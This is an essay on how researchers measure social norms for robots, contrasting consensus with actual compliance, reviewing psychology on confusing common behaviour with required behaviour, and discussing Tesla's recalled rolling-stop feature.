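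The surveys provide good evidence that norms depend on the place. Of the 56 most popular permissions in Sarathy's eight scenes, only five turned up in more than one scene. The surveys also found a lot of agreement, although the researchers' data cleaning probably made it look slightly higher than it was. In 2021 the researchers removed 17 of the remaining 339 respondents for answering Yes to five or fewer of the 28 actions that belonged to their scenes, reasoning that these people were uncooperative or had misunderstood. That is sensible in a study of reaction times, but in a measure of agreement it removes the most extreme disagreement before the count.

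### Whose rule the answers describe

All of these questions are about rules. A respondent who has often seen people eat in libraries can still answer that eating there is not allowed, and she is not asked what she has seen. At face value, then, the surveys measure the injunctive norm, the second half of the definition.

The survey wording does not specify whose rule respondents should report. "Are you allowed to do this here?" could mean "Do you think this is all right?", "Would the other people here mind?" or "Do the library's regulations permit it?" In Bicchieri's terms, respondents who read it the first way will report a personal normative belief, and those who read it the second way will report a normative expectation. The regulations are distinct from both, since visitors may neither agree with them nor enforce them. For some scenes, the 2021 study made an official reading more likely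 by giving respondents a role. Before seeing the picture of a vegetable harvest, they read that they were farm workers, who are largely supposed to do what their employer has told them to do.

Respondents can often confuse their own view with the community's without distorting a survey's results. A survey can count how many respondents approve of an action themselves or how many believe that their community approves, and the two totals agree as long as people judge one another correctly. When people misjudge their neighbors, the totals differ, and if some respondents gave their own view while others reported the community's, the combined figure would measure neither.

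Asking how strongly a community wants an action removes the doubt. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, asked people about words instead of actions. In the last of four studies, participants imagined joining a new community where somebody was teaching them the norms and described an action with a word such as "essential". They then rated from 1 to 11 how strongly "the community" wants its members to perform the action. "Suggested" averaged 5.36 and "required" 10.30. Respondents would be unlikely to mistake this for a question about their own opinions, and the same phrase would work for actions, as in "How strongly does the community want people to be quiet in this library?"

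### How consensus came to be called prevalence

Neither task included a question about how often people perform the behavior. Respondents didn't estimate how many library visitors are quiet or report whether they are quiet there themselves, and nobody counted the quiet visitors. The surveys therefore contain no direct evidence on the first condition in the definition, yet two of the papers use the word "prevalence" for the results.

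Malle, Bello and Scheutz explain prevalence as compliance by most of the community. They then write that the top eight prescriptions or prohibitions that people stated for various scenes "showed prevalence rates" between 94% and 21%. These figures come from the norms that people stated, not from anyone's behavior, and in the next sentence the researchers refer to "actual agreement rates". The 21% figure cannot be prevalence in their sense, because a norm that only 21% of a community obeyed would not be a norm under their own definition. It may instead be the share of respondents who thought of the norm, which would not show how many people obey it.

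The 2020 paper has the same problem. Malle and colleagues define prevalence as the extent to which a community "actually obeys the norm", but write that the share of respondents who call a norm applicable "indexes prevalence". In their summary, they say the tasks identify norms that a community "perceives to be prevalent and applicable", although respondents judged only whether the norms applied. Elsewhere in the paper they do distinguish the two, calling the share of respondents consensus and listing "perceived prevalence" and "consensus" as separate topics for future work.

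The library results show that such a share can be a poor measure of behavior. In Sarathy's listing task, 32% of respondents typed "being quiet" as something that one is allowed to do in a library. In the Yes-or-No task, which used the same picture, respondents accepted the library's own seven actions 99% of the time on average. Being quiet was one of the seven, so about 90% or more must have accepted it. The two figures cannot both be the share of library visitors who are quiet, and there is no reason to think that either of them is.

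Consensus can also stay the same when compliance changes. If everybody knows the rule, all respondents can answer that visitors are supposed to be quiet, whether 95% of visitors keep quiet or only 40%. Consensus would match compliance if respondents based their answers on their own conduct, but the question isn't about their conduct.

It is unclear what complying with a permission would mean. Someone who never uses the library's computers doesn't break the permission to use them, so the 97.2% in Sarathy's second experiment cannot be a rate of obedience. Sarathy and colleagues call their figures consensus and endorsement, which avoids the problem, and the 2021 paper uses the equally accurate term "community agreement".

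Malle, Bello and Scheutz also mention a proposal to treat prevalence as a confidence interval around the estimate of how strongly people demand an action. This gives the word yet another meaning, because a confidence interval normally narrows as more people answer the survey, whether or not more people obey the norm.

One could defend the figures as only a starting point for the robot. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that observation alone will typically not show how many people obey a norm, so the designer will have to "provide a starting value that can be updated" by watching people and asking them about their "norm perceptions and practices". The figures are a plausible first guess because people often do what they agree they ought to do, so in everyday settings high consensus probably goes with fairly high compliance.

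This defense depends on the robot being corrected about what people actually do, which the surveys did not ask about. In the game that Malle and colleagues propose for refining the robot's list, however, human teachers comment on the "normative appropriateness" of the robot's planned actions. They can tell the robot that it has mistaken the setting, missed a norm, or given a norm too much or too little weight. None of these corrections concerns how many people obey a norm, so the game would leave a starting value of 94% unchanged.

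A robot could correct the figure later by watching people, but this might take a long time. Suppose 94 of 100 respondents said Yes, and the robot treats their answers as if it had seen 94 of 100 visitors obey the norm. If the true rate is 60%, it would have to watch another 100 visitors before its estimate fell to 77%, and 580 before it fell to 65%. Designers could shorten this by giving the survey less weight. A simpler option would be to record the figure as consensus and leave prevalence blank until somebody measures it.

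### Whether the lists contain rules or typical activities

Respondents might answer an injunctively worded question with whatever people typically do in a place. Sarathy's list for the library gives reason to suspect this. Asked what one is allowed to do there, 84% of respondents typed reading and 68% typed studying, followed by sitting and checking out books at 47% each. The 32% who typed being quiet tended to list it late, at an average position of 7.5. For the jogging path, the most common answers were walking and running, at 87% each. These are the activities one would expect to see most people doing.

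The Yes-or-No task shows that the lists leave out many permitted actions. Respondents accepted about two thirds of the borrowed actions, and three quarters on the jogging path, though few of these had been popular answers for that scene. People are allowed to do a great many things in most places, and when they have a minute to name some, they evidently choose those characteristic of the place. An action's rank in the list therefore shows how readily people think of it, which need not match how firmly the community permits it.

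Typical activities are nearly always permitted, so a list of permissions cannot show whether respondents thought about rules or habits. Someone who answers "reading" for a library may still have understood the question, because reading is allowed there and it would be odd to list trivial permissions such as scratching one's ear.

Prescriptions are a better test, since most typical activities are not obligatory. Malle and colleagues mention "putting on sunscreen" among the norms that people typed in the 2020 study, presumably as a prescription for the beach. Many people at a beach do this and would advise others to, but they hardly demand it of strangers, so it seems to fail the second condition, as milk in coffee does. In the 2021 study, 62.5% of the ten most popular prescriptions for each scene also came up as permissions for that scene. Some overlap is inevitable because a community must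 allow whatever it requires. The overlap might also arise because both questions make people think of the same characteristic activities.

Malle and colleagues considered other explanations for their lists. In a follow-up study, they also asked people what they would *want* to do in the scenes and what came to mind. What people wanted to do overlapped with the prescriptions but was clearly distinguishable from them. The associations that came to mind were very different. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most popular prescriptions had a counterpart among the ten most popular associations. They conclude that the listing task elicits "genuine norm representations".

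These comparisons make it unlikely that people were naming what they would enjoy or whatever the picture made them think of. The second comparison is weaker evidence, though, because the first thing that comes to mind about a restaurant could be "food" or "candles", which are not activities. The researchers report no group that answered the question "What do people usually do here?", which is the comparison needed to distinguish injunctive norms from descriptive ones. They found consistent patterns whether they asked what people "should" do or what they were "obligated" or "required" to do, even though "should" is ordinarily the weakest of the three. Perhaps people list only real requirements whichever word they see, or they list the activities that suit the place and pay little attention to the word.

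In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Hemenway asked people to list activities that were "appropriate" in various scenes. They took the answers as evidence of how people categorize scenes. Malle and colleagues believe that such answers also reveal norms.

To find out how far typicality drives the lists, researchers could ask a new group what people usually do in the same eight scenes. If the answers closely matched the "supposed to" lists in content and order, those lists would be weak evidence of obligation. But a match would be hard to interpret for actions like queueing, which are both common and expected. The researchers would therefore also need to count how many people actually perform each action in real settings and find out how many would object to someone who didn't. Typicality affects the lists if respondents mention common actions more often than rare ones even when equally many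 people would object to their omission.

The Yes-or-No task allows a sharper test, because the researchers choose the actions. For the coffee shop, they could include adding milk, which is common but not obligatory, and clearing one's table, in a place where customers expect this but often neglect it. Respondents who think about rules should answer that one is supposed to clear the table but not that one is supposed to add milk, while those who think about habits should answer the reverse. The borrowed actions in the original surveys cannot serve this purpose, because the researchers chose them for being norms elsewhere and did not measure how common they were in the new scene. Psychologists have reasons to expect some confusion between what is common and what is right. Without such a test, it is fair to assume that the lists contain real information about rules, mixed with an unknown amount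 about what is typical.

Sarathy's team deliberately allowed some evidence from common behavior, because they wanted a learning algorithm that could use observations as well as survey answers. They suggest that a student seen reading in a library can count as endorsing the norm that reading is permitted there. Inferring a permission this way is a modest step, but it can go wrong. In their description of a library, one visitor is eating in an armchair despite a sign that forbids food. By the same reasoning, he would count as endorsing a permission to eat, although the algorithm could give the sign more weight than his behavior.

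### Other questions in robot studies

Many roboticists show people a robot's action and ask how appropriate it is. One such dataset, MannersDB+, contains 9,238 annotations by 444 people, who rated actions such as vacuuming, carrying drinks and starting a conversation in simulated living rooms. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) treat such ratings as personal preferences and predict them with techniques developed for recommending products. They object to the usual practice of averaging ratings, because one person may welcome a robot that serves drinks at a crowded party while another finds it distracting or risky. When their system took account of who was rating, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.57 for the best model.

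Part of this gain may come from people who give high or low marks to everything, a tendency that the system also learns. The result still suggests that an appropriateness rating depends a good deal on the rater, as a personal normative belief would. With SocNav1, a set of ratings by 12 people of how a robot moves around others, the best correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94. Where people largely agree, the average of their ratings is a reasonable measure of approval, and so of the injunctive norm. If half of them think that a robot may vacuum during a party and half think it rude, the average falls in the middle and matches neither opinion. In both cases, the ratings contain no information about what is usual. Often no usual practice exists to measure, because few households have a robot that starts conversations.

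Some surveys measure comfort or preference and call the result a norm. For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people about a self-driving golf cart in places such as shopping malls. Most questions were about how safe a maneuver felt or which one respondents preferred. In one scenario, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian. Respondents who imagined being the pedestrian mostly chose to step aside, often because they felt uneasy with a cart behind them, while those who imagined riding in the cart mostly wanted it to stay back. These answers are useful to an engineer, but they don't show whether anyone would disapprove if the pedestrian or the cart did something else.

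Other researchers ask directly what the robot should do. In *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) asked Chinese and American respondents to select the preferred action for a household robot in several scenarios, partly to learn which norms take priority over others. This kind of question measures opinions about robots, which may differ from the rules people apply to one another. Someone who leaves her own dishes until the morning may still think a robot should wash them at once.

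The Pepper robot in *What am I allowed to do here?* also asked about its own actions, but its only respondent was the experimenter. One person's answer expresses that person's permission and cannot establish consensus or prevalence. The experimenter answered that talking quietly was not permissible in the first library but was permissible in the second, and Pepper recorded the disagreement as uncertainty about libraries in general. It could not tell whether the two libraries had different norms or the experimenter had been inconsistent.

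*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), which also tests language models, draws its evidence for norms from how people interpret requests. The researchers wrote down norms for household tasks, such as "In a cooking task, you should cook with tools that are clean", and checked whether participants chose the object that the norm pointed to. Participants agreed less about some norms than others, and a rule to give priority to cleaning up hazards was among those with less agreement. The norms have injunctive wording, but a person's choice of object does not reveal the reason for it. Someone who picks the clean pan may think a dirty one would be unacceptable, or may only know that cooks normally use clean ones.

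Two other studies from 2026, both about software agents rather than physical robots, specify more carefully what they measure. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses a version of Krupka and Weber's game, which is designed to measure the shared view. Respondents judge whether each choice open to a person, or to a language model acting for a person, would be "socially appropriate", and can earn £0.50 for giving the most common answer. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, people in a group with software agents answered separate questions about what the group commonly does about charitable donations, what it believes one should do, and what they felt pressure to do. With 29 participants in the final sample, the study is weak evidence about donations, but it shows that researchers can ask about the two kinds of norm separately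 in one short questionnaire.

The table sorts these questions by what an answer measures.

| Question | Where researchers used it | What an answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Are you supposed, allowed or forbidden to do this here? | Sarathy and colleagues; Malle and colleagues | A rule, but whose rule is unclear |
| How strongly does the community want this? | Malle | Deontic force, as the respondent believes the community sees it |
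| Which rating of appropriateness will most respondents give? | *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* | Normative expectation |
| How appropriate is this robot's action? | Datasets that Ozbey and colleagues used | Personal normative belief, mixed with taste |
| How safe does this feel, and which option do you prefer? | Golchoubian and colleagues | Comfort and preference |
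| What should the robot do? | Li and colleagues | Personal normative belief about robots |
| Am I allowed to do this here? | Pepper, in *What am I allowed to do here?* | One person's permission |
| Which object fits the request? | *Where Norms and References Collide* | An interpretation, based on rules or on habits |
| What does the group commonly do? | *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* | Empirical expectation |

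The golf-cart survey comes close to measuring both kinds of norm in one of its nine scenarios. In that scenario, Golchoubian and colleagues asked respondents how much they agreed with several statements about the cart, including "I think this behaviour is appropriate" and "I would not have expected this behaviour". Someone could agree with both, for instance if the cart stopped to let her pass when she had assumed it would drive on. A single rating of appropriateness would not have recorded her surprise.

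## Why people's answers mix the common with the right

Even when respondents are asked plainly what people are supposed to do in a library, their answers can depend on what people usually do there. Most respondents have never heard library visitors discuss the rules, but they have seen how visitors behave and may take that as a clue to the rules. Psychologists have studied this tendency with other questions, and their results suggest which wordings it affects most.

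### What people mean by "normal"

Some everyday words combine the two kinds of norm. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people on Mechanical Turk about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. Their answers showed that "normal" did not simply mean "average". The groups put average viewing at 4 hours a day, ideal viewing at 2.3 and normal viewing at 3. For the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, they put the average at 35%, the ideal at 3.5% and the normal amount at 16%.

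The amount people called normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about seven expected by chance. The average had roughly twice the weight of the ideal in predicting what people called normal. In one of the exceptions, people gave 18 minutes as both the normal and the average time for a doctor to run late, and 4 minutes as the ideal.

To test whether ideals influence these judgments, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, along with a grade from A to F for how good each one was for hunting. They varied the average length and, separately, the length that earned an A. Participants then adjusted a picture until it showed a normal stagnar or, in a control group, an average one. Both the average length and the best length influenced the length people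 chose as normal. In the control group, answers did not shift toward the best length and, if anything, shifted slightly away from it.

The control group's answers are encouraging for survey designers because they show that people can report an average without mixing in the ideal if the question asks for an average. Asking what is "normal" in a coffee shop would be a poor way to learn about either kind of norm, because the answers would mix the two. Language models' answers show a similar mix. The experiment covers only part of what an injunctive norm is, however, because the best length for a hunting tool is not something a community demands of its members.

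The robot surveys avoided the word "normal", but their phrase "supposed to" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone should do something, or only that something is expected, as in "the train is supposed to arrive at noon".

### From what is common to what others approve of

Even when the wording is clear, respondents may have to guess what other people think. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) first studied this with an implicit association test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and respond faster when they associate the two categories that share a key. Participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In later experiments, they tended to infer that people ought to do what is common, and also that people commonly do what they ought to. They also confused the two in memory tasks, so a respondent who once read that most visitors whisper in a library might remember having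 read that they must.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer measure of the effect's size, from six studies with 2,671 people in all. Participants read about behaviors such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. In five of the studies, they rated each behavior, answered some trivia questions, and then rated it again after learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story were doing it. The table shows how far their answers moved, in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

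| Question | Change after hearing that 80% do it | Change after hearing that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people approve? | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do other people think it is? | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral do you personally think it is? | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely would you be to do it? | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that most people did something greatly raised participants' estimates of how much others approved of it, but hardly changed their own moral views. These results cover only behaviors that people tend to frown on, because ratings of admirable ones were already near the top of the scale. Participants presumably began by thinking that others disapproved, which left their estimates more room to rise than to fall and may explain why the 20% figure had a smaller effect.

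Asking what people "should" do did not solve the problem. In two of the studies, participants rated to what extent other people think you should do something. Answers from participants who heard 80% moved 28 to 30 points further up a 100-point scale than answers from those who heard 20%. The gap was 24 to 30 points for approval and only 1 to 6 points for participants' own moral judgments.

In a robot survey, asking how strongly "the community" wants people to be quiet makes it clear whose demand respondents should report. But it also requires them to guess what others want, and those guesses are influenced more by how common the behavior is than their own opinions are.

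The experiment cannot show how much frequency affects people's answers when nobody mentions a figure, as in the robot surveys. Some participants may also have worked out what the researchers expected, despite the trivia questions. Before participants saw any figures, their estimates of how common a behavior was already correlated with their estimates of approval (0.64) and of what others think one should do (0.73). This hints that people mix frequency with approval even without being given figures, but the correlations would also arise if people had noticed, correctly, that what others do usually matches what they approve of. People also do not always merge the two. Far more of Plaß's participants expected others to approve of a fair share than expected others to give one.

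Inferring frequency from approval is riskier still, because it depends on the kind of approval. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports six studies, and in several of them participants inferred that praised moral behavior is less common and less required. A customer who pays for a stranger's coffee earns praise because nobody has to do it. Everyone in the shop may approve of both this generosity and standing in line, but they demand only that people stand in line, so a survey that measures only approval could mislead a robot about its duties.

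### Whether commonness changes people's own judgment

Deutchman's participants mostly kept their own moral views, but in other experiments people's views changed too. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people use how common a behavior is as a shortcut for judging whether it is right. Its nine experiments tested this *common-is-moral heuristic* using a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and chooses how much to keep and how much to invest for the whole group's benefit.

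Participants watched other people play and judged their choices after every round. *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), a summary by Karolinska Institutet, where the team worked, reports that participants always thought investing was more moral than keeping the money. But they judged either choice to be more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made it. Their willingness to pay to punish selfish choices also depended on how common those choices were. They judged common behavior faster too, as one would expect if they were using a shortcut. In computer simulations by Lindström and colleagues, the moral norms of a population relying on this shortcut stayed stable for a while and then changed suddenly.

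There is another explanation, however, for why people judge selfish choices in this game more harshly when they are rare. A player who keeps her money while everyone else invests is taking advantage of them, but if the others are selfish too, she is only refusing to be taken advantage of. People can reasonably judge her more harshly in the first case without inferring that common behavior is moral. Economists found a similar pattern in *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (2010), where people's judgments of someone who contributed nothing depended strongly on what the others contributed. The results for generous choices are harder to explain this way. Investing among selfish players costs more and helps people who do not return the favor, so one might expect observers to admire it more when it is rare.

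The conflict with Deutchman's results may come from differences in the behaviors studied. People already have firm views about stealing a coworker's lunch, but they are unlikely to have views about a particular choice in an unfamiliar game. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* (2022) supports this explanation. Its participants found behavior in short stories more acceptable when more different people did it. The effect was much larger for morally neutral behavior than for good or bad behavior, and was significant only for neutral behavior. Deutchman and colleagues likewise found that frequency affected personal moral views more for conventions, such as the rule about talking in a library, than for harmful acts.

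Much of what a household or service robot needs to learn is neutral in this way. Respondents with no settled view on whether customers should clear their tables may form one by recalling what most customers do, even if the survey asks only for their own opinion.

Survey respondents will probably think of people like themselves. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) studied made-up behaviors in invented groups and then real health behaviors among members of different racial groups. The more common participants believed a health behavior was in their own group, the more moral they considered it. Its perceived commonness in other groups had a significantly weaker effect. A designer who recruits respondents online for a hospital robot may therefore give the robot both the habits and the opinions of the wrong community.

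Tworek and Cimpian (2016) argue that people tend to judge common behavior as right because of how they explain regularities. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, for example, someone is likely to mention that roses are beautiful and overlook the historical accidents that made them customary. If the custom exists because roses are beautiful, giving them seems good. Five studies with 629 children and adults gave results consistent with this account.

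### Children's rules

Children are more likely than adults to infer from what a group does that its members should do it. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) introduced participants to two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different foods, listened to different music and played different games. Participants then judged individuals who did or didn't behave like their own group, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad to depart from the group's habits, even though the habits were harmless. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share it. Children were also less critical when the researchers had presented the first characters as individuals rather than as members of a group.

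The adults' tolerance fits Deutchman's finding that frequency barely changes people's own moral views of familiar behavior. Adults might still infer from how common a behavior is that *other* Hibbles approve of it, which is closer to the judgment people make in a norm survey.

Three-year-olds may infer a social norm from seeing an action once. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues had an adult act in front of children of this age without any word or gesture to suggest a rule. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) describes how the children saw one person perform an arbitrary action with an unfamiliar object, then protested when someone else did something different with it. Schmidt's team concluded that young children are "promiscuous normativists", who spontaneously see rules where nobody has indicated any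 and apply them to everyone.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) disputes this interpretation. A single action by one person provides little evidence of a social rule, so the paper argues that the children more likely disliked having their expectations upset. They may have said "No!" or "must" because they had learned that such words make people change what they are doing. Making both actions equally familiar would be one test of this. If the children still protested against only one, surprise could not be the reason.

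### When most people misjudge the rest

Guessing approval from behavior can mislead an entire group. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one.

The classic example comes from *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993), which asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking habits at the university and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, the students put themselves at about 5.3 and the average student at about 7. If the sample was representative and the students were honest about themselves, they overestimated how comfortable other students were. Students could see others drinking but not their doubts, and those who hid their own doubts helped mislead everyone else. In another of the paper's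 studies, men's attitudes, though not women's, moved over a semester toward what they believed the average student thought, so a mistaken belief about a norm can become more accurate as people adjust to it.

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found a similar error about climate change in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, a much larger survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. While 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, respondents guessed on average that only 43% of people in their country would. Some of this gap may come from people promising more than they would pay, in which case the guesses were less wrong than they look. The question was also about what people would do, which is not quite the same as what they approve of.

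Because of pluralistic ignorance, it matters whether a survey asks people about their own opinions or other people's. Students at a Princeton party would have told a robot bartender that the others were fairly relaxed about drinking and that they themselves were less so. Their own opinions would give a better estimate of the injunctive norm, but their guesses about one another would still help explain their behavior.

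### When common behavior is good evidence of approval

Andreas Olsson, who led the common-is-moral research, says in Karolinska Institutet's summary that judging a behavior right because it is common rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values". This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to inferring that other people think the behavior is right. That inference goes from one fact to another and can be sensible.

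People have at least some reason to treat common behavior as evidence of what others demand, because communities tend to get what they demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that typically appear as common behavior, which sanctions and social pressure keep in place. Westra and Andrews start from a similar description in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*.

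Commonness is weaker evidence that a behavior is obligatory when more of the common behaviors are optional. Suppose people in a coffee shop regularly do 100 different things, 10 of them obligatory. If 9 of those 10 are common, and so are 27 of the 90 optional ones, then only 9 of the 36 common things, or a quarter, are obligatory. If 50 of the 100 were obligatory and the rates stayed the same, the share would be three quarters. The first case is closer to the truth, because most of what people do in a coffee shop, such as taking milk or looking at their phones, is surely optional.

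An observer can infer a rule from a common behavior more reliably by considering what else might explain it. Customers take milk because they like it, which explains the habit without any rule. But customers would rather be served at once, so if nearly all of them wait in line, something probably discourages them from pushing in. The inference is therefore strongest when people would rather not do something and others can see and punish those who don't do it. Even then, the cause may be a law or a locked door rather than the opinion of the other customers.

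Common behavior is better evidence of permission than rare behavior is of prohibition. Large numbers of people seldom do something openly if those around them would punish it, though littered streets show that people sometimes do what most of them disapprove of. Rarity is weak evidence of a prohibition because most rare behavior is merely unusual. Someone who judges only by frequency will also miss demands that often go unmet, such as clearing one's own table in some cafés.

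Pluralistic ignorance undermines the inference in a different way, because people then act on mistaken beliefs about one another's opinions. An observer at Princeton who watched more students drink would only have become more confident in the wrong conclusion, but asking the students privately what they thought could have corrected it.

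## The step from common behavior to obligation and where it fails

People who guess at a rule from what others do can draw on years of experience of which habits are optional. A robot that learns only from what it observes has no such experience. If it treated common behavior as obligatory, its reasoning would run as follows:

1. Most people here do A.
2. What most people here do is what they demand of one another.
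3. So people here demand A of one another.
4. Whatever they demand of one another, they demand of anyone here, robots included.
5. So the robot must do A.

A robot can act as though common behavior were obligatory even if that inference is not written into its program. This happens when the program copies the most frequent action in each setting. A designer makes the same inference by entering a list of typical library activities as the robot's duties.

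### Testing the steps

The main problem is step 2, which treats common behavior as something people demand. Malle and colleagues (2019) describe a beach on a warm day, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line to buy it. Visitors expect one another to stand in line, but they eat ice cream only because they want to. A robot that accepted step 2 would conclude that visitors have a duty to eat ice cream.

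Walking upright is even more common, but people do it because their anatomy makes it convenient. If it were a rule, wheeled robots and people in wheelchairs would be breaking it.

Step 2 gets people's attitudes toward cheating backward. Suppose most students in a course copy their homework. The teacher condemns this, and many of the students who copy may condemn it too. A tutoring robot that based its behavior on how common copying is would give students the answers.

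Step 4 fails when a rule applies only to people in a certain role. In a class of 25 pupils who raise their hands before speaking and one teacher who doesn't, 96% follow the rule. Malle and colleagues point out that an agent that learned from observing them would infer that the teacher is violating a norm. But the rule applies only to pupils. A robot's role may be harder to identify than a teacher's. A robot that serves coffee has no reason to stand in the customers' line, though some of the rules for baristas probably apply to it.

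Prohibitions cause difficulty even at step 1, because people who obey them usually do nothing an observer could count. The robot could instead count omissions and note that no customer reaches over the counter, but no customer juggles or recites poetry either. Most people omit almost every possible action almost all the time, so a robot that inferred prohibitions from common omissions would forbid nearly everything.

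A weaker version of step 2 is more defensible. Malle and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that the strength of a demand rises linearly with the share of people who comply, and also depends on other factors such as how severe the consequences are. They mention as exceptions that a demand can remain strong while compliance declines, and that many people may comply with a weak demand because doing so benefits them. The approximation is also meant for actions already known to be norms. If it were applied to everything people do, it would tend to imply a strong demand to walk upright, which nobody makes.

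### Three ways to misread a frequency

A robot that knows only how often people do something can wrongly conclude that common behavior is required, that common behavior is permitted, or that rare behavior is forbidden. These errors differ in how easy they are to notice and in whom they harm.

Treating common behavior as required assumes that people mostly do things because they must. For example, a robot that sees most customers take milk in their coffee may conclude that milk is required and pour it into every cup. Customers who drink their coffee black will notice and complain, so the robot has a good chance of being corrected. It would do more harm if it also enforced the supposed rule by reminding people to take milk.

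Reading common behavior as permitted is the most reasonable of the three readings, since large numbers of people seldom do openly what their community forbids. When this reading is wrong, though, the error is harder to detect, because bystanders who behave the same way have little reason to object to the robot's behavior.

Many permitted behaviors are rare, so a robot that treats rare behavior as forbidden will prohibit some of them. Suppose a robot at the door of a coffee shop watches 300 customers, and none of them brings a guide dog or reaches over the counter. The robot has the same evidence about both behaviors, and can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 1% of customers do each. If it bars both, it harms people with unusual needs, who are also the least likely to appear in its data.

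### Tesla's rolling stops

Many drivers slow down at stop signs without fully stopping. This "rolling stop" is illegal in most US states, according to Motor Authority, a car news site. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars do the same. The software was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that Tesla was testing with a limited group of customers.

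Tesla described the feature to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a document published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car could travel through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without first coming to a complete stop, provided that seven conditions held:

- Someone had enabled the feature in the system's settings.
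- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was traveling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

Tesla designed this behavior into the software, which did not learn it from watching drivers. Tesla did not explain in the report why it wanted the feature. The conditions resemble those in which an ordinary driver might roll through, and a designer could have reasoned that doing so on a clear road is acceptable because everybody does it.

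After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 affected vehicles and disable the feature through an over-the-air update planned for early February. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Other drivers may not have minded a slow roll through an empty intersection, in which case their injunctive norm allowed it. It was still illegal, and the regulator could object to the behavior of all 53,822 cars at once. A machine can therefore judge correctly what the people around it tolerate and still be wrong about what it may do, because others, such as regulators, also decide what is allowed.

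In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the system because it "may cause crashes". Failing to stop completely was again among the examples that Fortune (2023) took from the regulator's notice. Later that year, Musk demonstrated a new version that had learned from videos of people driving. According to InsideEVs, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. A system that imitated most drivers would therefore never learn to stop. Musk said that Tesla had trained the new version to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, but during the demonstration the car slowed at one sign without stopping and drove over the painted line.

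Tesla's *Article 39*, a later document about the system, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Imitating only good drivers is a sensible precaution, but somebody has to decide which drivers are good, and they cannot do that by counting what drivers do.

### Evidence that separates a rule from a habit

The simplest evidence of a rule is a sign or a spoken instruction, but Malle and colleagues note that communities state few of their rules this way. They describe four other clues that an observer can use:

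- *Uniformity.* People wait in line in much the same way, but they eat their ice cream in many different ways.
- *Cost to the person.* Everyone at the stand would rather order immediately. When people pass up something they would prefer, a norm may be the reason.
- *Benefit to others.* Tipping and holding doors open help somebody else. Conversely, rare behavior that visibly harms others, such as taking someone's ice cream, suggests a prohibition.
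- *Disapproval.* If people scold a customer who cuts in line, they reveal the rule to the offender and to anyone watching.

None of the first three is enough by itself. The table applies all four to the cases above and to one act of generosity.

| Behavior | Uniform? | Costly to the person? | Benefits others? | Do people object if someone doesn't do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
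| Eating ice cream | No | No, apart from the price | No | No |
| Walking upright | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copying homework | Often | No | No | No, they object if someone does |
| Paying for a stranger's coffee | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Walking upright passes the test of uniformity, and paying for a stranger's coffee passes the tests of cost and benefit, but neither is a duty. Disapproval sorts all five cases correctly, but people express it only when something goes wrong. Malle and colleagues observe that it is rarest in societies where most people comply, which is where one would want a robot to learn. Praise can't replace disapproval as evidence of a duty, because people aren't praised for ordinary compliance such as standing in line.

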